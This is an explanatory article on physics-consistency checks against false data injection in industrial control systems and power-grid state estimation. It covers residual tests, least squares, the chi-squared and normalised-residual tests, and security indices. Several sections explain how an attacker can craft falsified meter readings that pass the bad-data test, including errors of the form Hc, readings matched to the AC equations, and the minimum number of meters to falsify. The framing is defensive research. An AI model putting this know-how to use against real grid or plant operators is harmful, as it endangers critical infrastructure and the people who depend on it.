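# Physics-consistency checks for detecting false data injection in cyber-physical systems

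## Sensors, control systems and false readings

A cyber-physical system is physical equipment that computers measure and control over a network. Examples include power grids, water-treatment plants, refineries, gas pipelines, modern cars and some medical implants. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006 (Cardenas, *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, 2021). The people and programs that run such a system mostly rely on sensor readings rather than direct observation, so anyone who can falsify the readings can mislead them without touching a valve or a circuit breaker. False data injection means replacing true sensor readings with false ones before they reach the people or programs that rely on them.

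One defence is a physics-consistency check, which tests whether readings fit each other and a model of the physical process. Water that enters a pipe has to leave it somewhere, so if the measured inflow and outflow don't match, at least one reading is probably wrong. If an attacker alters a single reading, its mismatch with the others can expose the forgery. But an attacker with more access can alter several readings so that they still agree. Since the late 2000s, researchers have studied how much access and knowledge that takes, and how much damage the attacker can do while keeping the readings plausible.

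### One control loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the control loop, the basic unit of these systems, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller, usually a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a target, works out a command and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve, pump, motor or breaker, which changes the process. The sensor then measures the changed process, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

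In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues experimented with a simple loop of this kind in a room-size water-treatment plant. A sensor measures the water's pH. If the reading rises above 7.05, the controller switches on a pump that doses hydrochloric acid, and if it falls below 6.95, the controller switches the pump off. The controller relies entirely on the reading it receives, so when the researchers sent it a false high pH, the controller and pump worked as designed and kept adding acid to the water. Below a pH of 5, the water damages filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes.

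Grids, pipelines and water networks cover long distances, so their operators also rely on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a network that brings readings from remote sites to a control room. A central server polls the field devices at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example. It stores the values, raises alarms and displays the state of the system to the operators, who can change targets or send commands. Some installations have no automatic control loop. Their sensors report to a monitoring station, and a person decides what to do.

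In a power grid, the control centre also feeds the readings into state estimation, which computes the grid's most likely condition from many noisy, overlapping readings. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes how staff use the result to assess what might fail next and decide whether to act in advance, for example by raising a generator's output.

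Who is misled therefore depends on where along this route the data is falsified. If an attacker changes a reading between the sensor and the controller, the controller acts on the wrong value and normally passes it on to the control room. If the attacker changes it between the controller and the control room, the automatic loop continues on true values, and only the people and programs in the control room receive false ones. An attacker can also take over the controller itself, send harmful commands to the equipment and report normal operation to the control room. Cardenas warns that a monitor placed only on the control-room side can miss this entirely, and recommends monitoring at both levels.

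### What counts as false data injection

Cardenas marks eight points where an attacker can interfere with a control system, but attacks at only some of them produce false readings. A false command is a different attack, in which someone takes over a controller or an actuator and makes the equipment do what nobody ordered. Urbina and colleagues staged one on the acid pump, which stayed on despite the controller's "off" command. The pump also sent back messages stating that it was off, and an attacker may well combine false commands with false readings in this way. Blocking or delaying readings is a third kind of attack, which leaves the controller acting on stale values.

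A replay attack sends old readings in place of current ones. One version of Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of valid readings and played them back continuously. Replayed readings were accurate when the sensors took them, and they agree with each other because they came from a working plant, so they can pass any test that compares them only with each other. A test that also uses the operator's commands is more likely to detect them. For example, it can flag a reported tank level that does not rise after an operator opens an inlet valve.

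That last test does not show what is wrong, however. The valve may have stuck, the command may never have arrived, or the level reading may be false. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* therefore treats false commands and false readings as targets of the same monitoring. A broken sensor can also set off the same alarm. Its error is accidental, whereas an attacker chooses the error in false data injection, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from that difference.

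"False data injection" has a narrower meaning in much of the power-grid literature. Liu and colleagues introduced the term for malicious measurements that mislead state estimation and get past the grid's test for bad data. The broader meaning, any deliberate falsification of readings, is more useful for comparing grids with industrial plants, and it leaves open whether a given check catches the attack.

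### Authentic readings can be false

The standard defence against tampering in computer security is cryptographic authentication. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver uses the signature to verify that the message came from a holder of the key and was not altered on the way. Many industrial networks lack this protection. In guidance published on 10 February 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that many operators still use old protocols that "lack basic authentication and integrity checks", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades.

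Operators have been slow to adopt secure protocols for mostly practical reasons. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators told CISA that upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. They worried that an expired certificate could cause equipment to drop a critical safety message. Certain protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that older devices could not compute signatures in that time. Most industrial equipment also stays in service for at least 25 years, according to Cardenas, so much of it dates from a time when designers assumed that everyone on the network was trustworthy.

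Even if every device signed every message, the signatures would show only who sent each reading and that it arrived intact, not whether it was correct. An attacker who controls a sensor can sign false values with the sensor's own key. An attacker can also manipulate the sensor's surroundings without touching its electronics. Cardenas cites work in which sound from a loudspeaker disturbed a drone's gyroscope, making its output wrong though still authentic. *Veracity, Plausibility, and Reputation* notes that if someone submits false data to a secure infrastructure, "false data will be delivered securely", and proposes veracity as a separate security property.

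A physics-consistency check tests whether a reading's value is consistent with the system's physics, which a signature does not verify, regardless of who sent the reading. Signing still helps the check, because an attacker who could otherwise rewrite dozens of readings from one point on the network must instead break into the devices that hold the keys.

### Predict, compare, apply a threshold

All physics-consistency checks follow three steps. First, a model predicts what a reading should be. Engineers may derive the model from physical equations or fit it to records of normal operation. A program then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. If the residual, or some statistic computed from it, is larger than a preset threshold, the program raises an alarm. The simplest version raises an alarm when |*y* − *ŷ*| > *τ*, where *y* is the reading, *ŷ* is the prediction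 and *τ* is the threshold.

For example, one pipe carries 100 litres a minute into a junction, and two pipes, A and B, carry 60 and 40 out. Each pipe has a flow meter. Water is practically incompressible, so if the pipes are full and nothing leaks, the inflow must equal the total outflow. The residual is the reported inflow minus the two reported outflows.

| Reported flows (litres a minute) | In | Out A | Out B | Residual |
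|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three true | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A false | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A and B false, in agreement | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Inflow and A false, in agreement | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

A single false reading upsets the balance, but the alarm does not show which reading is false, because a false inflow reading of 110 or a leak in pipe A upstream of its meter would produce the same residual of 10. Two false readings whose errors cancel leave the residual unchanged, so lowering the threshold does not help. In general, if an attacker adds errors *a*, *b* and *c* to the inflow, A and B readings, the residual changes by *a* − *b* − *c*, and this check misses any errors for which that sum is zero.

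Additional meters make the attack harder. If pipe A has a second meter that is checked against the first, an attacker who wants to misreport that flow has to falsify both of them and one other meter.

The threshold cannot be zero because real meters are never exact. Suppose each of the three meters has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1 litre a minute. The residual then has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, litres a minute even when nothing is wrong. If a computer tests the balance once a minute, a threshold of 3 litres a minute produces around 120 false alarms a day. A threshold of 5 reduces that to five or six a day, and a threshold of 6 to about five a week. But a higher threshold also misses more real errors. If one meter develops a constant error of 4 litres a minute, each test has a 72% chance of catching it with the threshold at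 3, but only a 12% chance at 6. No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed errors, and an operator who receives 120 false alarms a day will soon stop responding to alarms.

Engineers often set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. The usual test in power grids, for example, uses a chosen probability of false alarm. Urbina and colleagues prefer to state the expected time between false alarms. A rate of 0.1% means little to an operator who does not know how often the test runs. Where attacks are very rare, even a low rate can mean that nearly all alarms are false.

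### When someone chooses the errors

The probabilities above hold for random errors. Random faults at the junction would almost never cancel. If each meter independently fails on one day in a thousand, two of them fail on the same day about three times in a million days, and their errors would still have to match. A designer concerned only with faults can reasonably ignore this case, but an attacker with access to two meters would obviously try to make the errors cancel.

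Cardenas argues that industrial safety and fault-tolerance mechanisms mostly assume failures that are independent and not malicious, and that an attacker gets past them by violating this assumption. NIST likewise cautions that redundancy in SCADA systems may not be enough to counter a malicious attack. In the power grid, an attacker can evade even methods developed for bad measurements that interact with one another, though these had seemed able to handle an attack. Liu and colleagues found that the methods for the simplified, linear grid model all relied on bad measurements producing large residuals, which carefully chosen ones need not do. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) reports that a better-designed residual test would not remove the problem, because the limit comes from the geometry of the measurements and not from any particular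 algorithm.

An attacker can also exploit the threshold. Someone who controls only one meter at the junction, but can see the other two and knows that the threshold is 6, can keep the residual just below 6 indefinitely. Urbina and colleagues assume an adaptive adversary like this, who knows the model, the test and the threshold and adapts to them. Their detector caught all the random attacks they first tried, but its detection rate against the adaptive adversary is zero by definition. They therefore measured how far the adversary could move the process without raising an alarm.

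An attack is stealthy with respect to a particular check if it keeps that check below its threshold. For example, the false 50–50 split at the junction satisfies the flow balance, but a pressure gauge or the position of a valve on pipe A might contradict it. The forgery cost of a stealthy attack has four parts: the readings the attacker must control, the knowledge the attacker needs, the timing required, and the effect the attacker gives up to avoid detection.

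The first part is the easiest to count. At the junction it is two meters, or three once pipe A has a spare. It also matters how hard each meter is to reach, and many grid meters are in physically protected substations.

To evade the check, an attacker must at least know which readings it compares and what relation it expects between them. A quick look at the pipework is enough to learn this for a pipe junction. For a power grid, the attacker needs the current network layout. Liu and colleagues point out that this layout changes often because of planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and is normally available only in the power company's control centre.

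An attacker must keep the false values in step with each other and with the changing process. If the false value for pipe A arrives one polling cycle before the matching value for pipe B, the flow readings do not balance for that cycle. If the true inflow then rises to 120, the false outflows must rise with it for as long as the attack lasts.

Staying undetected also limits what an attacker can achieve, which is less obvious but may matter most to a defender. An attacker who controls only the two outflow meters can misreport how the water divides, but the reported total has to stay close to 100 because the inflow meter is still accurate. The attacker therefore cannot use those two meters to hide a large loss of water upstream of the junction. Urbina and colleagues found the same kind of constraint in their plant. To stay undetected, an attacker has to follow the defender's model of the process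 closely, and the closer that model is to the real physics, the less harm the attacker can do.

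## How a power grid checks its meter readings, and what the check cannot see

Grid operators compared meter readings with physical laws long before anyone studied deliberate falsification. State estimation, which shows control-room staff the condition of the grid, also provides their main test for bad readings. Kekatos's *Lecture 10*, part of a university course on power systems, traces the statistical form of the method to papers by Fred Schweppe and colleagues in 1970.

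### What the control centre has to work out

The state of a grid is the voltage at every bus, which is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. In an alternating-current grid, each voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, so describing it takes two numbers, its magnitude and its phase angle. The phase angle measures how far the voltage's cycle runs ahead of or behind the cycle at a chosen reference bus. Active power, the part that does useful work, flows mainly from buses with a leading angle to buses with a lagging one. Anyone who knows every voltage and the electrical properties of every line can calculate all the power flows in the network.

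Most meters do not report the angles. One degree of a 60-hertz cycle lasts about 46 microseconds, so comparing angles at distant substations requires very precise clocks. Phasor measurement units take their time from GPS satellites and report voltages and currents, angles included, about 30 times a second. Ordinary SCADA meters report every four seconds or so and lack that timing. They supply voltage magnitudes, power flows along lines and power injections (the net power that enters the network at a bus). A program has to work back from these to the angles, using the model

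*z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*

where *z* is the list of *m* meter readings and *x* is the list of *n* unknown state variables, the voltage magnitudes and angles. The function *h* gives the value each meter should report if the grid is in state *x*. It follows from the laws of electricity, the properties of the lines and the current layout of the network. The last term, *e*, is the list of meter errors. Engineers usually assume that these errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, and that the error of meter *i* has a known standard deviation *σᵢ*.

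The program needs at least as many readings as unknowns, in suitable places. Operators normally have more, typically 1.7 to 2.3 readings per state variable, according to Kekatos. The check depends on this redundancy, because with only as many readings as unknowns, some state would fit almost any values. In 2015, the model used by MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, had 54,433 buses and 289,491 mapped data points (Overbye, 2020, *Lecture 16*). PJM, its neighbour to the east, runs its estimator every minute and gets a solution well over 98% of the time.

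Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* describes estimation as one step in a chain. First, a topology processor collects the positions of circuit breakers and switches and determines which lines are in service. Another program checks whether the available readings are enough to determine the state. The estimator then computes the state, and bad data detection tests the result. Where there are too few readings, operators add pseudo-measurements, such as an estimated load, and give them a much larger standard deviation than a real meter's. A bus with no generator and no customers needs no injection meter because its injection must be zero.

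### Three lines in a loop

The equations for *h* are nonlinear, so engineers often use a simpler version called the DC model. Despite the name, it describes alternating current. It sets all voltage magnitudes to their normal values, ignores losses, and treats the power flow on a line as proportional to the difference in angle between its ends. The model then becomes linear:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *H* is a table of numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns. Each row shows how one meter's reading depends on the state variables. The numbers stay fixed as long as the network's layout does.

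For example, suppose three equal lines connect buses 1, 2 and 3 in a loop. A generator at bus 1 supplies 80 MW, and customers use 10 MW at bus 2 and 70 MW at bus 3. The flows are *P*₁₂ = 30 MW from bus 1 to bus 2, *P*₂₃ = 20 MW from bus 2 to bus 3, and *P*₁₃ = 50 MW from bus 1 to bus 3. Each line has one meter, whose error has a standard deviation of 1 MW.

The angle difference between buses 1 and 3 equals the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3. Since the lines are equal and flow is proportional to angle difference, *P*₁₂ + *P*₂₃ = *P*₁₃. This rule resembles the flow balance at a pipe junction, but it holds because the angles have to add up around the loop, not because the three flows meet at one point.

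Two angle differences are enough to describe the state. If we choose units so that a difference of one produces a flow of 1 MW, the state is (30, 20) and *H* has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With three readings and two unknowns, *m* − *n* = 1.

Now suppose the meter on the first line reads 40 instead of 30. The readings are 40, 20 and 50, and no state fits them exactly. The estimator picks the state that fits best by weighted least squares, which means that it minimises

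*J*(*x*) = Σ (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))² / *σᵢ*²

Dividing by *σᵢ*² gives precise meters more influence than imprecise ones. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is also the state that makes the readings most probable. For the linear model, the estimated state is *x̂* = (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀWz*, where *Hᵀ* is *H* with its rows and columns swapped, and *W* is a table with the values 1/*σᵢ*² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

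For the loop, the formula estimates flows of 36.7, 16.7 and 53.3 MW. These satisfy the rule, but all three are wrong because the estimator has spread one meter's error across them. The residuals, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, are 3.3, 3.3 and −3.3 MW.

### Testing the residuals

To decide whether residuals are too large, the program first adds up their squares, each divided by the meter's variance. This sum is *J*(*x̂*), the value of *J* at the best fit. In the loop it simplifies to the squared mismatch divided by three:

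*J* = (*z*₁₂ + *z*₂₃ − *z*₁₃)² / 3

For the readings 40, 20 and 50 the mismatch is 10 MW, so *J* is 33.3.

When meters have only their ordinary errors, *J* follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, because the estimator adjusts *n* quantities to fit the *m* readings, leaving *m* − *n* independent ways for the readings to disagree. Overbye gives the average of *J* as *m* − *n* and its standard deviation as the square root of 2(*m* − *n*), so a value several standard deviations above average suggests a bad reading. With one degree of freedom and only ordinary errors, *J* stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases. If 3.84 is the threshold, a *J* of 33.3 is well above it and sets off the alarm.

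| Readings *P*₁₂, *P*₂₃, *P*₁₃ (MW) | Estimated flows (MW) | *J* | Alarm above 3.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 50 | 30, 20, 50 | 0 | No |
| 40, 20, 50 | 36.7, 16.7, 53.3 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 40, 20, 60 | 40, 20, 60 | 0 | No |

An estimator that runs every minute produces about 72 false alarms a day at a 95% threshold. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) uses a 99% threshold, which would reduce that to about 14.

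The chi-squared test raises an alarm but does not show which meter is at fault. For that, operators use the largest normalised residual test, which divides each residual by its own standard deviation:

*rᵢ* / √*Ωᵢᵢ*, where *Ω* = *R* − *H*(*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*Hᵀ*

*R* is the table of meter-error variances (the inverse of *W*), *Ω* is the corresponding table for the residuals, and *Ωᵢᵢ* is its *i*th diagonal entry, the variance of residual *i*. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because when a meter has few others to check it, the estimate follows its reading closely and even a large error leaves a small residual. With accurate meters, every normalised residual has a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond 3 is rare. If the largest normalised residual exceeds the threshold, the program removes that reading and estimates again, repeating this until the remaining readings pass. Another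 option, described in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020), is to keep the reading and subtract its estimated error.

In the three-meter loop, this test cannot identify which reading is wrong, because all three normalised residuals have the same size, 5.8. An error of +10 on either of the first two lines would produce the same mismatch as an error of −10 on the third, so the loop's single surplus reading is enough to detect an error but not to locate it.

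A fourth meter solves the problem. Suppose it measures the generator's output at bus 1 and correctly reads 80 MW, again with a standard deviation of 1 MW. If the first line's meter still reads 40, the normalised residuals for *P*₁₂, *P*₂₃, *P*₁₃ and the generator are 8.2, 5.8, 0 and −5.8. The program removes the reading for *P*₁₂. The other three readings, 20, 50 and 80, agree exactly, and the estimator uses them to recover the correct flow of 30 MW.

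Most bad readings have ordinary causes. Overbye and Kekatos list failing or uncalibrated instruments, reversed wiring, wrong conversion factors, and readings that SCADA collected at slightly different moments while the grid was changing. Simple checks on sign and range catch some of these before estimation starts. The grid model may also be wrong. If it shows a disconnected line as in service, accurate readings will not match it. Kekatos notes that such layout errors are easy to detect but hard to identify.

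The test cannot detect errors in some readings. Kekatos calls a measurement critical if the remaining readings are not enough to determine the state. Its residual is always zero, whatever its error, because the estimator has nothing to compare it with. If the meters on the direct line and the generator both fail, the other two meters in the loop become critical, and the control centre will accept any value from either one.

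### Errors that fit the model

The last row of the table shows a different failure. Two readings are each wrong by 10 MW, but the mismatch is zero because 40 + 20 = 60. The loop still has its surplus reading and no meter is critical, but the control centre accepts a state of (40, 20) when the true one is (30, 20).

Liu and colleagues proved the general result in 2009 and published an extended version in 2011. Let *a* be the list of errors that an attacker adds to the readings, with zeros for untouched meters. If *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*, the residual does not change. All such lists *a* make up the range of *H*, which contains every set of readings that error-free meters could produce under the linear model.

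The proof takes three steps:

1. The falsified readings are *z* + *Hc*. Putting them into the least-squares formula gives (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹*HᵀW*(*z* + *Hc*), which equals *x̂* + *c*, because (*HᵀWH*)⁻¹ cancels *HᵀWH*. The estimated state therefore moves by exactly *c*.
2. The new residual is the falsified readings minus the values that the new estimate predicts: (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*).
3. The two *Hc* terms cancel, which leaves *z* − *Hx̂*, the original residual.

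In the loop, *c* is (10, 0), and multiplying it by *H* gives errors of 10, 0 and 10 MW. Real readings also contain noise, so the residual would not be exactly zero, but the falsification would not change it. The false readings therefore pass the check if the true ones do. The same applies to the largest normalised residual test, because each individual residual is also unchanged.

The three readings in the loop define one point in three-dimensional space. The points that satisfy *P*₁₂ + *P*₂₃ = *P*₁₃ form a plane, and *J* is the squared distance from the readings to that plane, which is where the division by three comes from. The test measures only this distance, so it cannot detect an error that moves the point parallel to the plane, however large the error is.

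The plane has two dimensions because the state has two variables. In general, a grid with *n* state variables has *n* independent ways to change the readings without changing the residual, so a grid with 2,000 readings and 1,000 state variables has 1,000. Adding meters does not reduce that number, though it can increase how many readings an attacker has to falsify together.

In the loop, the meter that the attacker leaves alone reads 20 MW, which is correct in both the true state and the false one. If the control centre discarded the two falsified readings, it could not determine the state from what was left, which is also how Kekatos describes these attacks. Together, the falsified readings act like a group of critical measurements, even though each one alone can be checked against other readings.

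### Why methods for "interacting" errors missed it

Engineers already knew that several bad readings could mislead the largest normalised residual test. In the four-meter loop, for example, suppose the meters for *P*₁₂ and *P*₁₃ each read 10 MW too high, at 40 and 60, while the meters for *P*₂₃ and the generator correctly read 20 and 80. The readings disagree enough to fail the check, since *J* is 133 and the threshold for two degrees of freedom is 5.99. But the largest normalised residual, 11.5, belongs to the generator's meter, which is accurate. The program removes that reading, and the remaining three fit each other perfectly. A single 20 MW error at the generator would explain the readings just as well as two 10 MW errors on the lines, so a program that removes one reading at a time stops after removing the generator's.

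Engineers call errors like these interacting bad data. Liu and colleagues describe two remedies that engineers developed in the 1980s. Hypothesis testing identification selects suspect readings by their normalised residuals, then tests each one separately. Combinatorial optimisation identification searches for the combination of bad readings that best explains the disagreement.

Both methods improve the search for the faulty reading, but that search starts only after an alarm. Both rely on the usual test to raise that alarm, which checks whether the overall residual exceeds a threshold. Errors of the form *Hc* never trigger the alarm, so the search never begins. This weakness was already partly known. In 1989, Wu and Liu (a different Liu) published work on errors in the assumed network layout that the residual test cannot detect. The 2009 paper was the first to examine the weakness from an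 attacker's point of view.

The earlier paper warned of possible catastrophic consequences, while the 2011 journal version concluded that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". Both contain the same theorem, but the journal version gives more weight to how hard it is for an attacker to learn the network's layout and reach the meters.

The theorem holds for the linear model, which becomes inaccurate in large grids, so falsified readings based on it may have less effect there even if they pass the check. People also usually take part in control-room decisions, and an experienced operator might notice that a reported flow makes no sense for the time of day, even if it agrees with every other reading. Liu and colleagues did not test how often operators would notice.

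### The full AC equations

The linear model's inaccuracy raises an obvious possibility: perhaps an estimator that uses the full equations would expose the falsification. In the full AC model, the flow on a line depends on the voltage magnitudes at both ends and on the sine and cosine of the angle difference. Lines also carry reactive power, which moves back and forth without delivering net energy and is closely tied to voltage magnitudes. If losses are ignored, the active power from bus *i* to bus *j* is

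*Pᵢⱼ* = *VᵢVⱼb* sin(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)

where *V* is a voltage magnitude, *θ* is a phase angle and *b* is a positive number that depends on the line.

No direct formula gives the best-fitting state for these equations. The usual approach, the Gauss–Newton method, starts from a guess, replaces *h* with a linear approximation around it, solves the linear problem and repeats from the solution. Overbye works through a case with one generator, one load and one line, using six readings to estimate three unknowns: two voltage magnitudes and one angle. The first guess sets both magnitudes to 1 (their normal value) and the angle to zero. One step changes the magnitudes to 1.003 and 0.8775 and the angle to −0.2 radians (about −11 degrees), and later steps refine these values. Sometimes the steps never settle on an answer, which is one reason engineers still use the linear model.

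In the three-line loop, the sine makes the linear rule slightly wrong. Suppose the voltages stay at their normal values and each line can carry at most 100 MW, so that each flow in MW is 100 times the sine of the angle difference. If *P*₁₂ is 30 MW and *P*₂₃ is 20 MW, then *P*₁₃ is 48.5 MW rather than the 50 MW given by the linear rule. Any falsification based on that rule is therefore slightly wrong too.

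| Readings in the AC loop (MW) | *P*₁₂ | *P*₂₃ | *P*₁₃ | *P*₁₃ required by the AC equations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30 | 20 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 0 |
| 10 MW added to two readings | 40 | 20 | 58.5 | 57.5 | 1.0 |
| 40 MW added to two readings | 70 | 20 | 88.5 | 82.9 | 5.6 |
| Matched to the AC equations | 70 | 20 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 0 |

The linear falsification of 10 MW leaves a gap of 1 MW, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary meter error. At 40 MW, the gap is about twice the size needed to trigger a 95% test. The AC equations therefore help mainly against large falsifications. They also help more in this loop than in a lightly loaded network, where the angle differences are small and the linear model is nearly exact.

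Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested this on real control-room software that used a nonlinear estimator and the largest normalised residual test. They ran it on a simulated network of 27 buses and 40 branches and tried to misreport the flow on one line, whose true value was −14.8 MW (the minus sign shows direction). Changing only that reading succeeded for errors up to 20 MW. When the error exceeded 30 MW, the software detected and removed the reading.

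They then changed several readings together, using a deliberately crude linear model that ignored reactive power and the grid's current state. Errors of 50, 100 and 150 MW in the target reading triggered no bad-data alarm. With the 150 MW error, the false reading was 135.2 MW and the software estimated the flow at 137.5 MW. At 200 MW the estimator failed to converge. The largest undetected error was more than half the line's nominal flow of 260 MW. This is strong evidence that a nonlinear estimator alone is not a reliable defence, although it comes from one target line in one simulated network, and the software gave every meter equal weight.

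The more recent simulations by Hoque and colleagues are somewhat more favourable to the defender. A falsification designed on the linear model generally failed the AC chi-squared test, and passed only when the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the network's layout. The two studies are compatible, since Teixeira and colleagues also assumed an attacker with detailed knowledge of the network. How much error gets through depends on the meters' precision, the threshold and how far the falsified state is from the true one.

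An attacker can still evade the check by using the AC equations too. The table's last row shows readings matched to the sine formula, which leave no gap. More generally, if the true state is *x* and the attacker picks another state, *x*ₐ, adding *h*(*x*ₐ) − *h*(*x*) to the readings turns *h*(*x*) + *e* into *h*(*x*ₐ) + *e*. Meters with the same small errors would report exactly these values if the grid were in state *x*ₐ, so a test that checks only whether the readings fit some physically possible state cannot distinguish them from genuine ones.

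With the AC equations, the possible sets of readings form a curved surface instead of a flat plane, and the residual test still measures how far the actual readings are from that surface. A linear falsification moves the readings in a straight line, so they gradually leave the surface. One that follows the curve keeps them on it, where the test cannot detect the change. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* describes this geometric limit, which also holds for detectors that learn the surface's shape from past data instead of calculating it from the equations.

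Hoque and colleagues checked the AC case in simulation. Their smaller test network had 14 buses, 72 readings and 27 state variables, so *J* should average about 45. They shifted one angle by 4 degrees and adjusted the readings to match. *J* averaged 43.6 both with and without the falsification, and the largest normalised residual stayed at 2.47, below the threshold of 3. The falsification also went undetected in a network of 118 buses, where *J* was 417, well under the threshold of 539, while the estimated angle was wrong by 4.02 degrees.

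The AC equations do make the attacker's task harder in one respect, because the attacker has to know roughly what state the grid is in. In the linear loop, a 10 MW change on the first line always requires a 10 MW change on the direct line. In the AC loop, the matching change depends on the power already flowing. It is about 9 MW when *P*₁₂ is 30 MW, but about 8 MW when *P*₁₂ is 60 MW.

The equations also limit how large a falsification can be. Since a sine never exceeds one, no physically possible state puts more than 100 MW on a line in this loop. Teixeira and colleagues point out that the linear model has no such limit, so an attacker who relies on it may send values that no real grid could produce.

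Phasor measurement units do not remove the blind spot either, although they report angles directly. If the state is written as the horizontal and vertical components of each voltage, their readings depend on it linearly. For an estimator that uses only these units, *z* = *Hx* + *e* is therefore not an approximation, and the theorem applies exactly. The units still provide additional cross-checks. Liu and colleagues cite work that used them to make critical measurements redundant, so that the residual test could catch errors in those measurements.

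The residual test does not check whether a physically possible state is also likely. Loads across a region tend to rise and fall together, so a grid's state normally stays within a small part of the range that physics allows. Hoque and colleagues added a test that compares the estimated state with the usual pattern of past estimates. In the 14-bus network, this test flagged the falsified angle once the error reached about 0.36 degrees, even though the residuals had not changed.

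## What it takes to falsify grid readings unseen

In the three-line loop, one false reading sets off the alarm, but two matching false readings do not. A real grid has thousands of meters, and the number an attacker would have to falsify together varies greatly by target. Researchers have calculated that number for several test grids. They have also found that an attacker needs to know less about the grid than the first papers assumed.

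### The security index

Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson, in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks* (2010), proposed a measure of the access an attacker needs. The security index of a reading is the smallest number of readings, including that one, that an attacker must falsify together to change it without changing the residual. For reading *k* in the linear model, the index is

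*αₖ* = the smallest possible number of non-zero entries in *Hc*, where entry *k* of *Hc* equals 1

Errors of the form *Hc* are the ones the residual test cannot detect. Fixing entry *k* at 1 ensures that the target reading changes. The size of that change does not affect which readings change, because doubling every error leaves the same readings unchanged.

A critical measurement has an index of 1 because no other reading can be used to check it. Each reading in the three-meter loop has an index of 2. After the generator's meter is added, each has an index of 3.

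Engineers already studied redundancy by calculating how much each reading influences the estimate of every other. Sandberg and colleagues used a small network to show that this method can be misleading. In that network, bus 1 is linked to buses 2 and 3, and bus 2 is linked to bus 4. Two of its five meters are at opposite ends of the same line.

| Reading | Readings that influence its estimate | Security index |
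|---|---|---|
| Power entering at bus 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Flow from bus 1 to bus 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Flow between buses 1 and 2, measured at bus 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Flow between buses 1 and 2, measured at bus 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Flow from bus 2 to bus 4 | 1 | 1 |

Some of the first four readings are easier to falsify than others, though all four look equally well checked. A false flow to bus 3 can be checked only against the power entering at bus 1, so an attacker needs to falsify just those two readings. A false flow between buses 1 and 2 must also agree with the meter at the other end of the line.

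### Why large grids have small indices

Even in a large grid, a bus usually has lines to only a few others, so changing the estimated angle at one bus affects few readings. If all the other angles stay the same, the only readings that change are the flows on that bus's lines and the power injections at the bus and its neighbours. With a meter at both ends of every line and an injection meter at every bus, changing the angle at a bus with *d* lines affects 2*d* flow readings and *d* + 1 injection readings, or 3*d* + 1 in total. That is 4 readings for a bus at the end of a single line and 10 for a bus with three lines.

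This formula does not include the size of the grid. *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* (Dán and Sandberg, 2010) placed meters this way on two standard test grids, one with 14 buses and 54 meters, the other with 118 buses and 490 meters. On both grids, an attacker could change most readings by falsifying only six others.

Liu and colleagues found similar numbers when they simulated attacks on five test grids, using the linear model. On the largest, with 300 buses, 411 lines and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to put a specific error into one angle usually needed to falsify about 10 meters, and always fewer than 40. The formula gives about 9 meters for that grid's average of 2.7 lines per bus. Putting specific errors into ten angles at once took between 55 and 140 meters. If the attacker did not care which angle was wrong, 4 meters were enough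 on all five grids, as the formula predicts for a bus at the end of a single line.

These figures assume that the attacker can choose the meters. When Liu and colleagues picked meters at random, the attacker needed 30 to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. On the 300-bus grid, even 30% is more than 330 meters. Much of the difficulty is therefore in identifying and reaching particular meters.

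An attacker can sometimes falsify fewer readings by shifting the angles across a whole region than by shifting the angle at a single bus. If all the angles in one part of the grid shift by the same amount, the flows within that part do not change, because they depend only on the differences between angles. The only readings affected are the flows on the lines that connect that part to the rest of the grid and the injections at the ends of those lines. If two large regions were joined by one fully metered line, an attacker would therefore need to falsify only four readings, however many meters each region contained.

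To find the index of a flow reading, an operator has to divide the grid so that the two ends of the line fall on different sides and an attacker would have to falsify as few readings as possible. Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks*, proved that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also found an efficient exact method for grids where every flow and injection has a meter. The same method gives good approximations for other grids, so operators can use it to find their most vulnerable readings.

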